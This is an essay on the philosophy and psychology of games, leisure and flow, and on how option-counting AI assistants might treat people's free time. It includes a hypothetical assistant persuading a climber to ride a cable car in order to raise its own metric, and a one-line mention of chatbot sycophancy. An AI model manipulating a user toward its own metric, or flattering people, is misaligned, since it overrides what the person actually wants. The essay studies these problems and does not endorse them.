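Suits distinguishes three goals that a runner can have at once: to cross the line first, to win, and to take part in the race. Crossing the line first is a state of the world, which she could bring about by cheating. Winning also depends on how she reached that state, because she must have followed the rules. Taking part is an activity, which she can do even if she loses. A score based on a list of end states will naturally include the first goal and omit the other two.

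### What a lift to the summit adds

Suppose Ada sets out to climb a mountain that has a cable car. On foot, she can end the day on the summit or back in the valley, which gives two states, or 1 bit. With a cable-car ticket, she would reach the top early enough that she could also walk on to either of two villages on the far side, for a total of four states, or 2 bits. An assistant that counts options would therefore buy the ticket.

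Having the ticket doesn't end Ada's game, because she can leave it in her pocket and walk. People still climb high summits that anyone rich enough can reach by helicopter. But using the ticket also scores higher on the measure than walking. If Ada walks, at noon she is halfway up the path, too late to go back for the cable car, and can reach only the summit or the valley. If she rides up, she can still reach all four places at noon. This difference is worth one bit, which gives the assistant a reason to persuade her to ride. If it succeeds, she will reach the summit with more options but without having climbed the mountain.

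Some help can't be set aside once it is given. For example, Ada is playing chess online against a friend, in a position with one winning move that she would find one time in ten. Her assistant runs a chess engine and shows her the move. This doesn't raise her plain empowerment, because the move was already legal and her actions could already have produced the win. It does raise her power under Heitzig and Potham's metric, which allows for human error. With their suggested ζ of 2, a checkmate she would reach one time in ten adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the sum over her goals. If her only other goal is losing, which she can always do, her power is log₂ 1.01, or about 0.01 bits. Once she has seen the move and can win with certainty, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit.

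Once a hint has shown a chess player the winning move, she can no longer find it herself. A designer might try to record this loss by listing "checkmate by her own play" and "checkmate with help" as separate goals, which is possible if goals can be whole paths. The hint then removes 0.01 from the sum for the unaided win and adds 1 for the aided one. The metric still favours the hint by a wide margin because it gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably, and an unaided win is always unreliable in a good game, at least against an opponent worth playing.

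Guessing Ada's goal, the usual alternative to counting her options, can also fail here. An assistant that watched Jones would probably conclude that he wanted to be at C, and would reopen the road through B. It needs to learn that the restriction is part of what he wants.

The case for counting options is stronger for games as a whole than for moves within them. Rules take away means, but they also create things to do, such as castling in chess or scoring a hole in one in golf. Suits thought people play largely to use abilities that ordinary life gives them no chance to use, and remarked that a good golf swing is useless outside golf. If "a round of golf" is on the list of outcomes, a measure can count a new golf course, or Ada's learning to play, as a gain, but it still gives her no reason to play the ball where it lies instead of moving it somewhere easier.

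### Giving up a shortcut and losing the way out

None of this shows that Ada is better off with fewer options overall. When she walks past the cable car, she gives up a way of reaching the summit, but she can change her mind at the next station. If the assistant locked the stations to protect her climb and a storm came in, she would have lost the freedom to stop.

Suits uses a grim example to separate the limits within a game from limits on what a person may do to keep playing it. Mario is driving in the race of the century when a child crawls onto the track. The rules disqualify any car that leaves the track, so Mario runs the child over and finishes the race. Suits argues that Mario was still playing a game, though people are inclined to say he wasn't, since games limit what players may do and he would do anything. Mario would have stopped playing if he had cut across the infield, because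 that limit belongs to the race. He should have accepted disqualification, but the limit he ignored was on what a person may do in order to *go on* racing, and no rule of a game supplies that.

A player's reasons for stopping come from outside the game, and the player needs to be able to act on them. An option count is useful here because locking the stations removes states from Ada's list and lowers her score, which gives the assistant a reason to keep the stations open.

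Freedom is also part of what makes the activity play. Huizinga and Caillois both list it as a feature of play, and on Yorke's reading of Suits, nobody can be playing a game that they have to play. Hurka's example of a pure professional golfer complicates this. The golfer plays only for money and has no interest in golf, yet he obeys the rules in order to play golf, and it would be absurd to deny that he is playing it. Hurka concludes that he is playing a game but not playing *in* it, because play in that sense is done for its own sake. If the golfer needs the money for his rent, he is in much the same position as Ada when she dreaded performing at her cousin's wedding.

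The option to quit can change a game. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of a book about a technological utopia considers climbers who find an ascent meaningless unless they could die. They might climb in a zone where no machine will rescue them, but one of them could then fall into a crevasse and shout that she regrets her choice. The review suggests agreeing on a safe word and leaves open whether zones without one should be legal. Few hobbies raise the problem in this form, since players can usually quit without risking more than the game, as when a chess player resigns.

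### Difficulty and the struggle

If the goal of a game is trivial, it is fair to ask what makes pursuing it worthwhile. Hurka's answer in *Games and the Good* is difficulty. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement for most people, and building up a business is, largely because the second is hard. Rules that forbid the easy means usually make a game hard too. (Rock, paper, scissors is an exception, and Hurka thinks it isn't a very good game.)

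Hurka supports this with the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives its users any experience they like. People attached to it may think they are climbing Everest, but they never reach a goal. Hurka argues that they lack a match between mind and world that isn't due to luck. The two forms of this match are knowledge and achievement.

In a simple model Hurka also gives, each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected achievements are worth 7 units. If one top goal depends on two others, and each of those on two more, the same seven are worth 7 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 17. Suppose Ada's climb has this structure, with the summit at the top, two long pitches below it and two awkward moves in each. If she rides the cable car instead, she reaches the summit but achieves almost no other goals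 on the way, which is worth about 1 unit. The cable car raised her option count by a bit, but riding it gives her some 16 fewer units than climbing on Hurka's scale, which measures what she achieves rather than what she could reach.

Hurka finds a second source of value in the lusory attitude, because he holds that loving a good thing for what makes it good is a further good. An amateur climber accepts the rules partly because they make the climb hard, and so loves the difficulty itself. Someone who climbed only because the cable car was shut would have the good of doing something difficult, but not the further good of loving the difficulty.

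Difficulty also helps explain why a process with an end point, such as a climb or a jigsaw, can have final value. Hurka sees no reason to believe, as Aristotle tended to, that when a process aims at a product, the product must be better than the process.

The model has some awkward results. If bad weather turns Ada back just below the summit, she loses 7 of her 17 units, which seems too many after a good day's climbing. Hurka is unsure why people admire the brute strength in weightlifting but not in pie-eating contests. Difficulty also adds little value to Ada's guitar playing on the evenings when she plays three easy songs. Tasioulas, in his half of the exchange, argues that play, not achievement, is the primary good in games. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that counts both as goods, which seems sensible because the easy songs and the hard climb both seem worthwhile, for different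 reasons.

In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes achievement players, who want to win because winning is worth having, from striving players, who temporarily adopt the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. In the party game Twister, for example, the best part is when everybody falls over, but it's only funny if they were trying to stay up. The players have to want to succeed and be able to drop that wish as soon as the game ends.

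Striving play explains why the chess engine's hint would be so unwelcome. During the game, Ada sincerely wants to checkmate her friend, and the hint would let her do it. But she adopted that goal an hour ago to have something to think hard about, and the hint would take away the thinking. An achievement player might mind just as much, since a win with an engine's help doesn't really count.

Nguyen rejects Hurka's account partly because difficulty is a "commonplace" value, which people also find in such things as winning a just war. In a review of the book, Hurka calls this objection puzzling. He agrees that games offer the aesthetic experiences Nguyen describes, but doubts that these account for as much of games' value as difficult achievement does. Nguyen answers in *Defending Games* that games are distinctive because their value, which could be achievement, beauty, education or fitness,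 must have some special connection with the struggle against obstacles. This disagreement hardly matters for an assistant, because on either account removing the obstacle removes the value.

### Children who take the long way round

The preference for needless obstacles appears early in childhood. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, gave four- and five-year-olds tasks in which they had to fetch something or search for it. The children were efficient when the task was simply to get the thing, but when they were playing, they did more work than the task required. In another experiment, children who watched someone act inefficiently inferred that the person was playing.

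Chu and Schulz were responding to the view that play is rational exploration, in which children weigh costs and rewards against the information they expect to gain. An earlier version, *Exploratory play, rational action, and efficient search* (2020), proposed that a defining feature of human play is that children overturn their normal preferences and set themselves problems. The experiments fit that proposal, but they don't show that the children valued the extra effort for itself. Chu and Schulz suggest that such behaviour may help learning in the long run. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Play* also mentions the possibility that even a frivolous problem gives people a structure in which to form ideas and plan, so a child chasing a pretend monster may simply enjoy having something to think about.

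Four-year-olds who watch someone take a detour can treat it as evidence of play, and an assistant would need the same skill. A program built on the assumption that people take the most efficient route to what they want, apart from random mistakes, will treat the detour as a mistake and try to correct it.

### When there is nothing left to do

Suits disliked Aristotle's dictum that people should play in order to work. He pointed out that a trade unionist who asks for shorter hours doesn't want to go bowling so that he can return refreshed to the assembly line. Suits reversed the dictum to say that people work in order to play.

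*The Grasshopper* considers the extreme case. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026), Suits defines prudence as giving up something good only when that is necessary for something better, while trying to reduce such sacrifices to zero. The ideal of prudence is therefore "its own extinction". Suits then imagines a world that has reached this ideal, where machines supply every material need, people are in perfect mental health, and nobody has to strive for anything. Suits argues that the inhabitants would soon run out of things to do unless they played games, because a game calls for effort even when nothing needs doing. One of them might build a house by hand, though he could have had it instantly, because carpentry takes skill.

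Whatever else these games offered, they would not give players more options. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), success in them wouldn't earn anyone money or access to other opportunities.

Suits has the utopians themselves object that such a life would be trivial. In lines quoted by Mitchell, they come to feel that if their lives are merely games, those lives are "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, then pass laws against the computers. Eventually carpentry becomes necessary work again and games become pastimes. In the earlier paper, Suits replied more bluntly that telling a devoted driver that racing is just a game is like telling Beethoven that the quartets are just music. That comparison answers the charge that games can't be serious, but it doesn't show that they could fill a whole life.

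Hurka is more specific about what utopians would lack. They could go through every step of farming or medicine as a game, but if a button would do the same job, they would never have the good of actually feeding or curing anyone. He ranks Nelson Mandela's achievement above Garry Kasparov's for a similar reason. He doesn't accept that games are the supreme good, but he thinks such a world could still be better on balance than one with hunger and disease. Yorke objects that we can't know what games utopians would play, because their lives would be so unlike ours, and that we therefore have no good reason to accept Suits's ideal.

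*Deep Utopia* (2024), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which AI has made human effort unnecessary for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as the shallower problem, which a culture of hobbies, arts and conversation could largely solve. The deeper problem, for Bostrom, is that even self-improvement becomes pointless if nanobots can exercise your body while you sleep.

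In such a world, people could have almost any state just by asking, so an option count would be close to its maximum whatever they did. Every evening would get about the same very high score. Ada could not use the count to choose between a round of golf and staring at the wall, just as she could not use it when she was dying and every evening scored zero.

Bostrom's suggestion is close to Suits's. In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he proposes "artificial purpose". People could set themselves arbitrary goals that include a limit on the means, as golfers do, since otherwise they could ask the AI to achieve them. He expects some people to call these purposes fake, because nobody needs the ball to go into the hole. Part of his answer is that other people can make a purpose real. If A cares about B, and B wants A to do something personally, no machine can do it for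 A. Traditions are similar, because a ceremony performed by robots wouldn't keep the tradition going.

If Ada's sister wants to hear Ada play, neither a better guitarist nor a recording will do. Purposes like this are familiar in ordinary life, though Astral Codex Ten finds the simplest versions gimmicky, such as a friend who promises to be sad unless you climb Everest. Hammerton notes that Bostrom never works out how to weigh a loss of purpose against the pleasures that might make up for it.

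## Flow and how it is measured

A golfer who has accepted an arbitrary goal can become so absorbed in reaching it that she loses track of time. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called this absorption flow. In *Flow: Positive Human Behavior*, he traces the idea to chess games he played as a ten-year-old in 1944 and 1945, while the war was destroying the world he knew. Chess let him forget the war for hours, but only against opponents near his own level, because strong players were no fun and his mind wandered against weak ones.

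Csikszentmihalyi began his research with painters. According to *Experiences of absorption and smooth performance during flow* (Koivisto, 2026), he watched them ignore hunger and tiredness while a painting was going well, then lose interest soon after finishing it. If they had been working for the sake of the finished painting, they should have cared more about it once it existed. He concluded that the work was autotelic, or rewarding in itself.

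### Interviews with climbers and chess players

Csikszentmihalyi and his graduate students then interviewed people who put a lot of time into activities that brought most of them little money or fame. The interviewees included 30 rock climbers, 30 basketball players, 30 modern dancers, 55 chess players and 30 composers. Each interviewer knew the activity they were asking about. *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety*, the 1975 book that came out of this work, concentrated on climbing, chess, dancing to rock music and surgery. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, Csikszentmihalyi later wrote that the professional literature had generally ignored it.

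People doing very different activities described much the same experience. Durcan, Holland and Bhattacharya's *A framework for neurophysiological experiments on flow states* (2024) quotes a climber who felt in harmony with something else and a writer who thought "the fingers" were doing the work, not the brain.

Csikszentmihalyi drew nine features of flow from such accounts. Three are conditions that help it start: clear goals, immediate feedback, and a challenge that matches the person's skill. A climber knows where she is going, and if her foot slips she knows at once that she chose the wrong hold. The other six describe the experience. The person concentrates on the task, no longer feels separate from what she is doing, stops being self-conscious, feels in control, loses her normal sense of time, and finds the activity worth doing for its own sake.

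Games fit these conditions well because their rules provide a goal and a difficulty, as Suits's definition requires. Ada's guitar playing also fits them well, since she hears a wrong chord immediately.

Work can also meet the conditions for flow. Csikszentmihalyi's book *Flow* (1990) describes families of weavers in northern Italy who designed their own patterns and took turns at the looms. They all said weaving was the activity they enjoyed most, ahead of fishing, travelling and television. Surgeons often described operating in the same way, though some who only removed tonsils or appendices were bored. Csikszentmihalyi also called some people autotelic, including a welder in Chicago, meaning that they find challenges in tasks that would bore most people.

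### What people were doing when the pager went off

Interviews about flow rely on memory, and people may remember their best climbs more readily than their average ones. Csikszentmihalyi's group avoided this problem by using the experience sampling method, in which a pager goes off at random times during the day and the person writes down what she is doing and rates how she feels. By the time of his later book *Finding Flow*, the Chicago laboratory had collected about 70,000 of these reports from some 2,300 people.

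In *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989) used the method to follow 78 adult workers for a week. The great majority of flow came at work. Whether the workers were in flow mattered more to the quality of the moment than whether they were at work or at leisure, on every measure except relaxation and motivation.

In *Flow*, Csikszentmihalyi describes a study of more than 100 workers. Each time a pager went off, eight times a day, they rated on ten-point scales how much challenge they faced and how much skill they were using. The researchers counted a moment as flow if both ratings were above that person's average for the week.

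| | Flow | Apathy (both ratings below average) |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 54 percent | 16 percent |
| At leisure | 18 percent | 52 percent |

People in every kind of job were in flow more often at work than in leisure. Managers were in flow for 64 percent of their working moments and 15 percent of their leisure, and blue-collar workers for 47 and 20 percent. Yet people reported in the booklet that they wished they were doing something else much more often at work, even when they were in flow, a mismatch psychologists call the paradox of work.

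Csikszentmihalyi thought people were ignoring their own experience in favour of a stereotype that work is a burden. He also argued that jobs come with goals and feedback, while people have to organize their free time themselves. For people who lived alone and didn't go to church, Sunday morning was the worst part of the week, because they had no set activity after breakfast. He rejected the suggestion that workers were too tired for anything demanding, pointing to Alpine farmers who worked longer hours than most Americans and then took up demanding hobbies.

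The definition of flow explains some of the gap. Bosses and customers set challenges that require skill, so the "flow" category will include a lot of work regardless of how people feel about it. The definition also guarantees almost everyone some flow. If the ratings of challenge and skill were unrelated and each was above average half the time, a quarter of all moments would qualify, even in a bad week. The actual share was 33 percent. Csikszentmihalyi noted that it might be under 1 percent by a much stricter standard. The figure for work also leaves out the quarter of working time that people spent gossiping, daydreaming or doing personal business.

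Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, tried to separate the experience of flow from these conditions. They paged 100 employees seven times a day for a week and measured flow with a ten-item questionnaire, scored from 1 to 7. They also divided leisure into active and passive.

| | Flow | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 5.28 | 4.92 |
| Active leisure | 5.20 | 5.45 |
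| Passive leisure | 4.33 | 5.24 |

Work overall still scored highest for flow, but only slightly above active leisure. Creative pastimes such as gardening, painting and making music scored 5.72, higher than any kind of work, but they accounted for only 87 of nearly 4,500 reports. People were happier and less tense at leisure than at work, even when the leisure was passive. So a person who would rather be at home may be judging her experience accurately and giving more weight to happiness than to absorption. Engeser and Baumann add that the question about "something else" is a loose test, because a person answering it compares the present task with every alternative she can think of, including her favourite hobby.

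### Leisure without flow

These results make it hard to equate leisure with flow. An accountant can be in flow while preparing a tax return that she would do only for pay. Ada can lie in bed listening to the rain for no further purpose and score as apathetic, because listening takes no skill and presents no challenge. Pieper's example of leisure, looking at a rose, would get the same result. The pager data show that work is often absorbing and that much free time isn't, but they don't show that people have more leisure, in Aristotle's sense, at work.

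Csikszentmihalyi complained that people listen to records by millionaire musicians instead of making music, and he called mass culture a parasite of the mind when people consume it passively. Aristotle would have recommended listening over playing. Engeser and Baumann's category of passive consumption, which includes listening to music and watching television, scored low on flow but higher on happiness than the core tasks of people's jobs, so a measure of absorption would miss whatever is good about these activities.

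### Twenty-four definitions in 42 studies

Researchers disagree about what flow is as well as where it occurs. In *Investigating the “Flow” Experience*, Abuhamdeh (2020) reviewed 42 studies from the preceding five years and found 24 ways of measuring flow. Seventeen of the studies left out enjoyment, although Csikszentmihalyi had always treated flow as enjoyable. Many mixed the conditions for flow with the experience itself, for instance by averaging responses to "my goals were clearly defined" and "I had total concentration".

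Abuhamdeh mainly objects that most studies treat flow as a matter of degree. Csikszentmihalyi's climbers were describing something rare and intense, and Abuhamdeh argues that "low flow" makes no more sense than "mild rage". Researchers began treating flow as a matter of degree partly for practical reasons, since a laboratory that waits for rare experiences will collect very little data, whereas everybody can rate how absorbed they were. Abuhamdeh would call what these ratings measure task involvement, which psychologists were already studying under that name.

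According to *Fostering flow experiences at work* (2023), changing someone's job can make flow more frequent or longer, but can make it stronger only if flow comes in degrees rather than being all or nothing. The paper adopts a compromise in which flow begins at a threshold and varies in strength above it.

Even the match between challenge and skill is disputed. *A critique of the Dispositional Flow Scale-2 (DFS-2) and Flow State Scale-2* (2022) cites a study in which a perfect match could leave people bored, though all the study's participants were students who had recently been on a ski trip. The critique also reports that questions about clear goals work poorly for elite athletes.

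Koivisto found that two parts of flow can be linked to different results. When 400 people thought up unusual uses for ordinary objects, those who felt absorbed tended to have more creative ideas, while those who felt their thoughts were running smoothly had more ideas but less creative ones. Koivisto describes the experience as only partial flow. A single score would average absorption and smoothness and hide this difference.

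### Bits inside an activity

Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, tried to replace the verbal list of conditions with one quantity. They started from an idea in social psychology that people find an activity more interesting in itself the more closely they associate the means with the end. They then noticed that empowerment, which links actions to later states, looks like a mathematical version of that association. Their proposal is that flow rises with the mutual information between means and ends:

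I(M; E) = H(E) − H(E | M)

E is the outcome a person wants, and M is the state she brings about to get it. In darts, M might be whether the dart hits the bullseye and E whether she wins a prize. As in the formula for empowerment, H is uncertainty in bits, so I(M; E) is high when the prize is in real doubt until the dart lands and settles it.

To vary this quantity, the researchers built a simple computer game in which the player tries to press the space bar before a grey tile vanishes. If she succeeds, the tile changes colour. Whether she hits or misses, she then gets either a jackpot (a pleasant picture and ten cents) or an unpleasant picture and no money. The researchers told players how likely a jackpot was after a hit and after a miss, but not that the computer fixed the hits in advance. It showed some tiles for 750 milliseconds, long enough to hit easily, and others for 250, which made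 a hit almost impossible, so players felt that they had been just in time or slightly too slow.

Suppose a player hits half the tiles, and a jackpot follows 90 percent of hits and 10 percent of misses. Jackpots then come half the time, so H(E) is 1 bit. Once she knows whether she hit the tile, the chance of a jackpot is either 90 or 10 percent. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so I(M; E) is 0.53 bits. If a jackpot follows every hit and no miss, no uncertainty remains, and I(M; E) is the full 1 bit.

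| Tiles hit | Jackpot after a hit | Jackpot after a miss | I(M; E) | Average winnings per tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits | 5 cents |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 5 cents |
| 80% | 90% | 10% | 0.36 bits | 7.4 cents |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 0.36 bits | 2.6 cents |

The theory predicts that the second game will absorb people more than the first, though it pays the same. The third pays the most but should absorb them less than either, because someone who hits 80 percent of the tiles usually knows what is coming. The last two games should be equally absorbing, though one pays nearly three times as much as the other.

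### Five experiments

In the first two experiments, with 365 and 249 people, each person played two versions of the game for 50 tiles each. Hit rates ranged from 20 to 80 percent, and the chance of a jackpot after a hit ranged from 60 to 100 percent. Players then rated how immersive, engaging, engrossing and addictive each version was. Flow rose with the mutual information, I(M; E), in both experiments, and a statistical model's estimates of flow for all the settings correlated at 0.88 with the theory's values. Neither average winnings nor the match between challenge and skill explained the result. In the second experiment, games with more mutual information seemed less well matched to people's skill.

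The second experiment also measured behaviour. Players responded faster and more steadily in games with more mutual information, which suggests they were paying closer attention. They were more likely to choose those games when asked which they would play again, but their enjoyment ratings did not rise significantly.

Other explanations were still possible because games with high mutual information also gave players, for example, a stronger sense of control and a larger gap between the value of a hit and a miss. The third experiment, with about 240 people, separated these factors. Everyone hit half the tiles and won ten cents for each hit. A miss cost nothing in the neutral game and two cents in the punishing game. In the mixed game, it cost nothing or two cents with equal probability, and the colour of the tile showed which.

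The neutral and punishing games each have 1 bit of mutual information, and the mixed game has 1.5 bits because it has a third possible result. The mixed game absorbed people most, and the other two absorbed them about equally. The neutral game should have been the most absorbing if people simply dislike losing money, and the punishing game should have been if the threat of a loss holds their attention. People also enjoyed the mixed game more than the punishing one, though not significantly more than the neutral one.

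Perhaps any informative sequence of events is absorbing, even to an onlooker. In the fourth experiment, 941 people either played the tile game or watched it, and flow rose with mutual information only for the players. (A coding error lost the exact settings for the players, so the researchers reconstructed them from what happened in each game.)

The fifth experiment tested the theory with existing games. The 397 participants played 50 rounds each of Rock, Paper, Scissors and Odds vs. Evens against a computer that chose at random. Rock, Paper, Scissors has three equally likely results, which gives it 1.58 bits, while Odds vs. Evens has two, which gives it 1 bit. Players earned three cents per win and lost one cent per loss, which made Odds vs. Evens slightly more profitable, but they found Rock, Paper, Scissors more absorbing and more enjoyable.

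This is strong evidence that mutual information affects how absorbed people feel in simple games. The researchers registered four of the five experiments in advance. They departed from some of their planned rules for excluding participants, but the effects on flow and attention held under nearly every alternative rule. The effects on enjoyment were less robust. It is also less clear that anybody was in flow. Pressing the space bar for 50 tiles is very different from rock climbing, and by Abuhamdeh's standard the ratings measured task involvement rather than flow. Durcan and colleagues raise a similar doubt about laboratory research in general, because it seldom uses activities that people have chosen and practised.

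Melnikoff and colleagues don't claim that mutual information is the only cause of flow. They also point out that M and E depend on how a person sees her task. For example, one darts player may care only about hitting the bullseye, while another may care about how close she gets. This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to test on activities as open-ended as playing the guitar for an evening.

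### Why an option count misses it

Mutual information can track absorption in I(M; E) but not in the formula behind Ada's 3 bits, because the two formulas apply it to different things. Either of the first two tile games in the table leaves a player with $2.50 on average after 50 tiles. She can do the same things with the money whichever game she played, so a count of her later options gives both games the same score. I(M; E) is nearly twice as high in the second game because it measures how much uncertainty each tile resolves while she is playing.

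The same is true of Ada's guitar playing. Suppose she is working on a song with a hard chord change, plays the change cleanly about half the time, and hears at once whether the song holds together. Each attempt then carries about 1 bit of information. None of those bits remains the next morning, when she can reach the same eight states as before.

An option count wouldn't measure flow even inside the game. Suppose every hit wins and the player can choose whether to press the bar. If she can hit only half the tiles, her choice can carry at most 0.32 bits into the result. If she could hit every tile, she could win or lose at will, so her choice could carry a full bit and empowerment would be at its highest. But flow would be at its lowest, because there would be nothing left to find out and I(M; E) would fall from 1 bit to zero.

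Rock, Paper, Scissors is an even clearer case. Against an opponent who chooses at random, a player's choice makes no difference to her chance of winning, so her empowerment over the result is zero. I(M; E) is still 1.58 bits, because M includes the opponent's hand. I(M; E) also uses the probabilities she actually faces as she plays, without the "max" in the formula for empowerment.

### Slot machines

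Melnikoff and colleagues offer slot machines as evidence for their theory. A player has little idea what she will win until the reels stop, and then she knows exactly. If the symbols had nothing to do with the payout, or never changed, she would surely get bored.

A slot machine's score depends on its prizes. One that paid a single fixed prize on every tenth spin would have only 0.47 bits, less than the first tile game, so the example needs a good spread of payouts. But the theory allows a machine to score higher than Ada's guitar, and players can be deeply absorbed in such a machine while losing their rent money.

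A high flow score may therefore show that an activity absorbs someone, but not that the activity is good for her or that she would approve of it on reflection. The questionnaire in the first three experiments counted "addictive" towards flow, though the results were the same without that item. Counting options does better here, because money Ada loses on a slot machine is money she can't use for anything else. An assistant that protects her options would therefore have a reason to steer her away from the casino, while one that aimed only to keep her absorbed would lack that reason.

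### Getting better at something

Melnikoff and colleagues speculate that flow exists to help people learn. On their account, when an activity has high mutual information, the connection between means and end is worth discovering, and absorption keeps people doing the activity. But a slot machine player may keep playing for years after she has learned what the symbols mean, when she has little left to discover.

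A rival account ties flow to learning progress, which is how fast a person's errors are shrinking. On this account, people like tasks of moderate difficulty because they improve slowly at tasks that are too easy or too hard. Lu, van der Linden and Bakker (2024), in *The Neuroscientific Basis of Flow*, tested this account on 52 people with a game about serving juice to gnomes. The player stops the juice as it fills a bottle, then learns whether she got the amount right or how far off she was.

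The red gnome orders the same amount until the player gets it right, then switches to a new one, so the player keeps working toward new targets. The blue gnome always orders the same amount, so the player soon has little left to learn. The yellow gnome changes its order every time, so the player can succeed only by luck. Lu and colleagues varied how exact the player had to be, and people rated the three gnomes as equally challenging.

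| Gnome | Progress people felt | Flow | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (new target after each success) | 5.25 | 4.69 | 3.18 |
| Blue (same target) | 3.66 | 4.01 | 3.79 |
| Yellow (random target) | 2.19 | 2.99 | 4.78 |

People experienced more flow when they were improving. Brain recordings suggested that at these times they also prepared more for the next bottle and took in the feedback more thoroughly. This pattern appeared over whole runs of attempts rather than from one bottle to the next.

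The result counts against the mutual-information theory under one description of the game but not under another. If M is whether a guess hits the target and E is whether the gnome is satisfied, M determines E, and I(M; E) depends only on how often players succeed. They needed an average of 3.4 attempts per success with the red gnome, 6.9 with the blue and 5.3 with the yellow, which gives roughly 0.87, 0.60 and 0.70 bits. The theory then ranks the yellow gnome above the blue, but players ranked it well below. If M is instead the amount of juice poured, it predicts fairly well whether the blue gnome will be satisfied and very poorly whether the yellow one will, so the theory gives the right order. Because M can be chosen so freely, it is hard to say what result would refute the theory.

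Learning progress, in turn, doesn't easily explain the hand games. Nobody can get better at Rock, Paper, Scissors against a random opponent, yet people still found it more absorbing than Odds vs. Evens. Both accounts could be partly right. Neither predicts much flow when Ada plays three easy songs she has known for years, because she makes few mistakes and isn't improving. If those evenings are still worth having, their value must come from something other than flow.

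Farrokh, Davids and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards an ecological dynamics theory of flow in sport* that existing theories have had limited success in explaining or predicting flow because they place it inside the mind. They propose studying the athlete and her surroundings as one system. A steep slope already looks exciting to a keen skier, and on their view that excitement belongs to the relation between the slope and her abilities. They offer testable predictions but no data yet.

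Brain recordings have not replaced asking people either. In another experiment, reported in *Disentangling the effects of task difficulty and effort on flow experience*, Lu (2025) had people look for differences between images. The flow they reported rose and fell with their effort, but the brain response meant to indicate flow did not follow the same pattern. According to Farrokh and colleagues, Csikszentmihalyi doubted that neuroscience had much to offer the study of flow and preferred people's own descriptions.

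## What assistants do with people's free time

Researchers have tested option-counting assistants mainly in small simulated worlds, simple games and coding. No one seems to have published a test on people's leisure. Ellis and colleagues describe earlier work on empowering assistants as typically using grids or settings like video games, and they believe they were the first to train a language model this way. The closest test to play is the spacecraft game that Du and colleagues used, but the assistant's job was to help the pilot land safely, regardless of whether the pilot enjoyed the game.

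One simulation, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), is relevant to shared homes. An assistant that maximized its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 106 of the simulated layouts. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the score helped the bystander in 52 percent of those layouts and made no significant difference to them in the rest, but the user earned less reward overall. So if Ada's assistant freed her evening by passing the washing-up to her flatmate, counting his options as well might protect him but help her less.

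Other evidence, from ordinary language models and from people, gives some idea of what happens when an assistant puts a value on free time, gives advice about it, schedules it or takes over a leisure activity. This evidence doesn't test the option count itself.

### The price of an hour

Suppose Ada's dentist wants to move her appointment back an hour, into the time she had set aside to play guitar, and offers a small discount. An assistant that manages her calendar could accept or refuse for her, but it would need some idea of what the hour is worth.

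He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, gave five language models a similar choice. They told each model which country the user lived in and asked whether to accept a payment, ranging from $1 to $25, for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. For each of 193 countries, they estimated the payment at which the model switched from no to yes, and they repeated the test with three wordings.

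| Model | Average price, Europe | Average price, Africa | Variation between countries that average income explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $20.70 | $13.10 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $6.60 | $2.30 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | $6.30 | $1.10 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $8.80 | $4.60 | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $18.50 | $16.50 | 24% |

The last column covers the 113 countries with income data. For DeepSeek and GLM, a country's average income alone predicts the model's price fairly well. He and colleagues suggest that these models may have picked up the economists' idea of opportunity cost, in which an hour is worth what a person could have earned in it.

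There is a decent argument for valuing free time at a person's wage. If Ada could work an extra hour for $20 and plays the guitar instead, the hour is presumably worth at least $20 to her. But the wage is only a minimum, and it applies only if she can choose her hours. A retired man who can't find work has no wage to value his free hours by, though they might be the best part of his week. Opportunity cost also gives an hour with the guitar the same value as an hour in a waiting room because, like the option count, it values the hour by what else Ada could have done with it.

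The other three models followed income much less closely, and their answers depended more on the wording. Mistral's average prices ranged from $9 to $18 across continents with two of the wordings, but with the third its price was $25 for every country. Whether Ada keeps her free hour can also depend on the model. If she lives in Europe and the dentist offers $10, the averages suggest that DeepSeek, GLM and GPT would give up the hour and the other two would refuse.

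A low price for someone in a poor country isn't necessarily unfair, because all the offers were in US dollars, which buy more there. Still, DeepSeek and GLM set prices below the overall trend for every South American country with data, even after He and colleagues adjusted for national output per person and local prices. The researchers take no position on what a fair price would be.

The experiment also measured the harm from a delay, which isn't quite the same as the harm from lost leisure. Ada might play before the dentist instead of afterwards and lose nothing. A real assistant would also know more about her than just her country. It could look at what she had turned down before, for instance, or ask her.

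### Advice from a chatbot

An assistant that advises Ada leaves the decision with her. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, compared advice from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Reddit on 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a forum with more than two million members who want to become more disciplined. They recruited people who give advice in their jobs, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to compare two highly voted human replies with a reply from each model. The raters didn't know which was which.

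Evaluators ranked both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 above the highest-voted human reply, and the gap grew when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, the tendency to please people rather than offer objective guidance.

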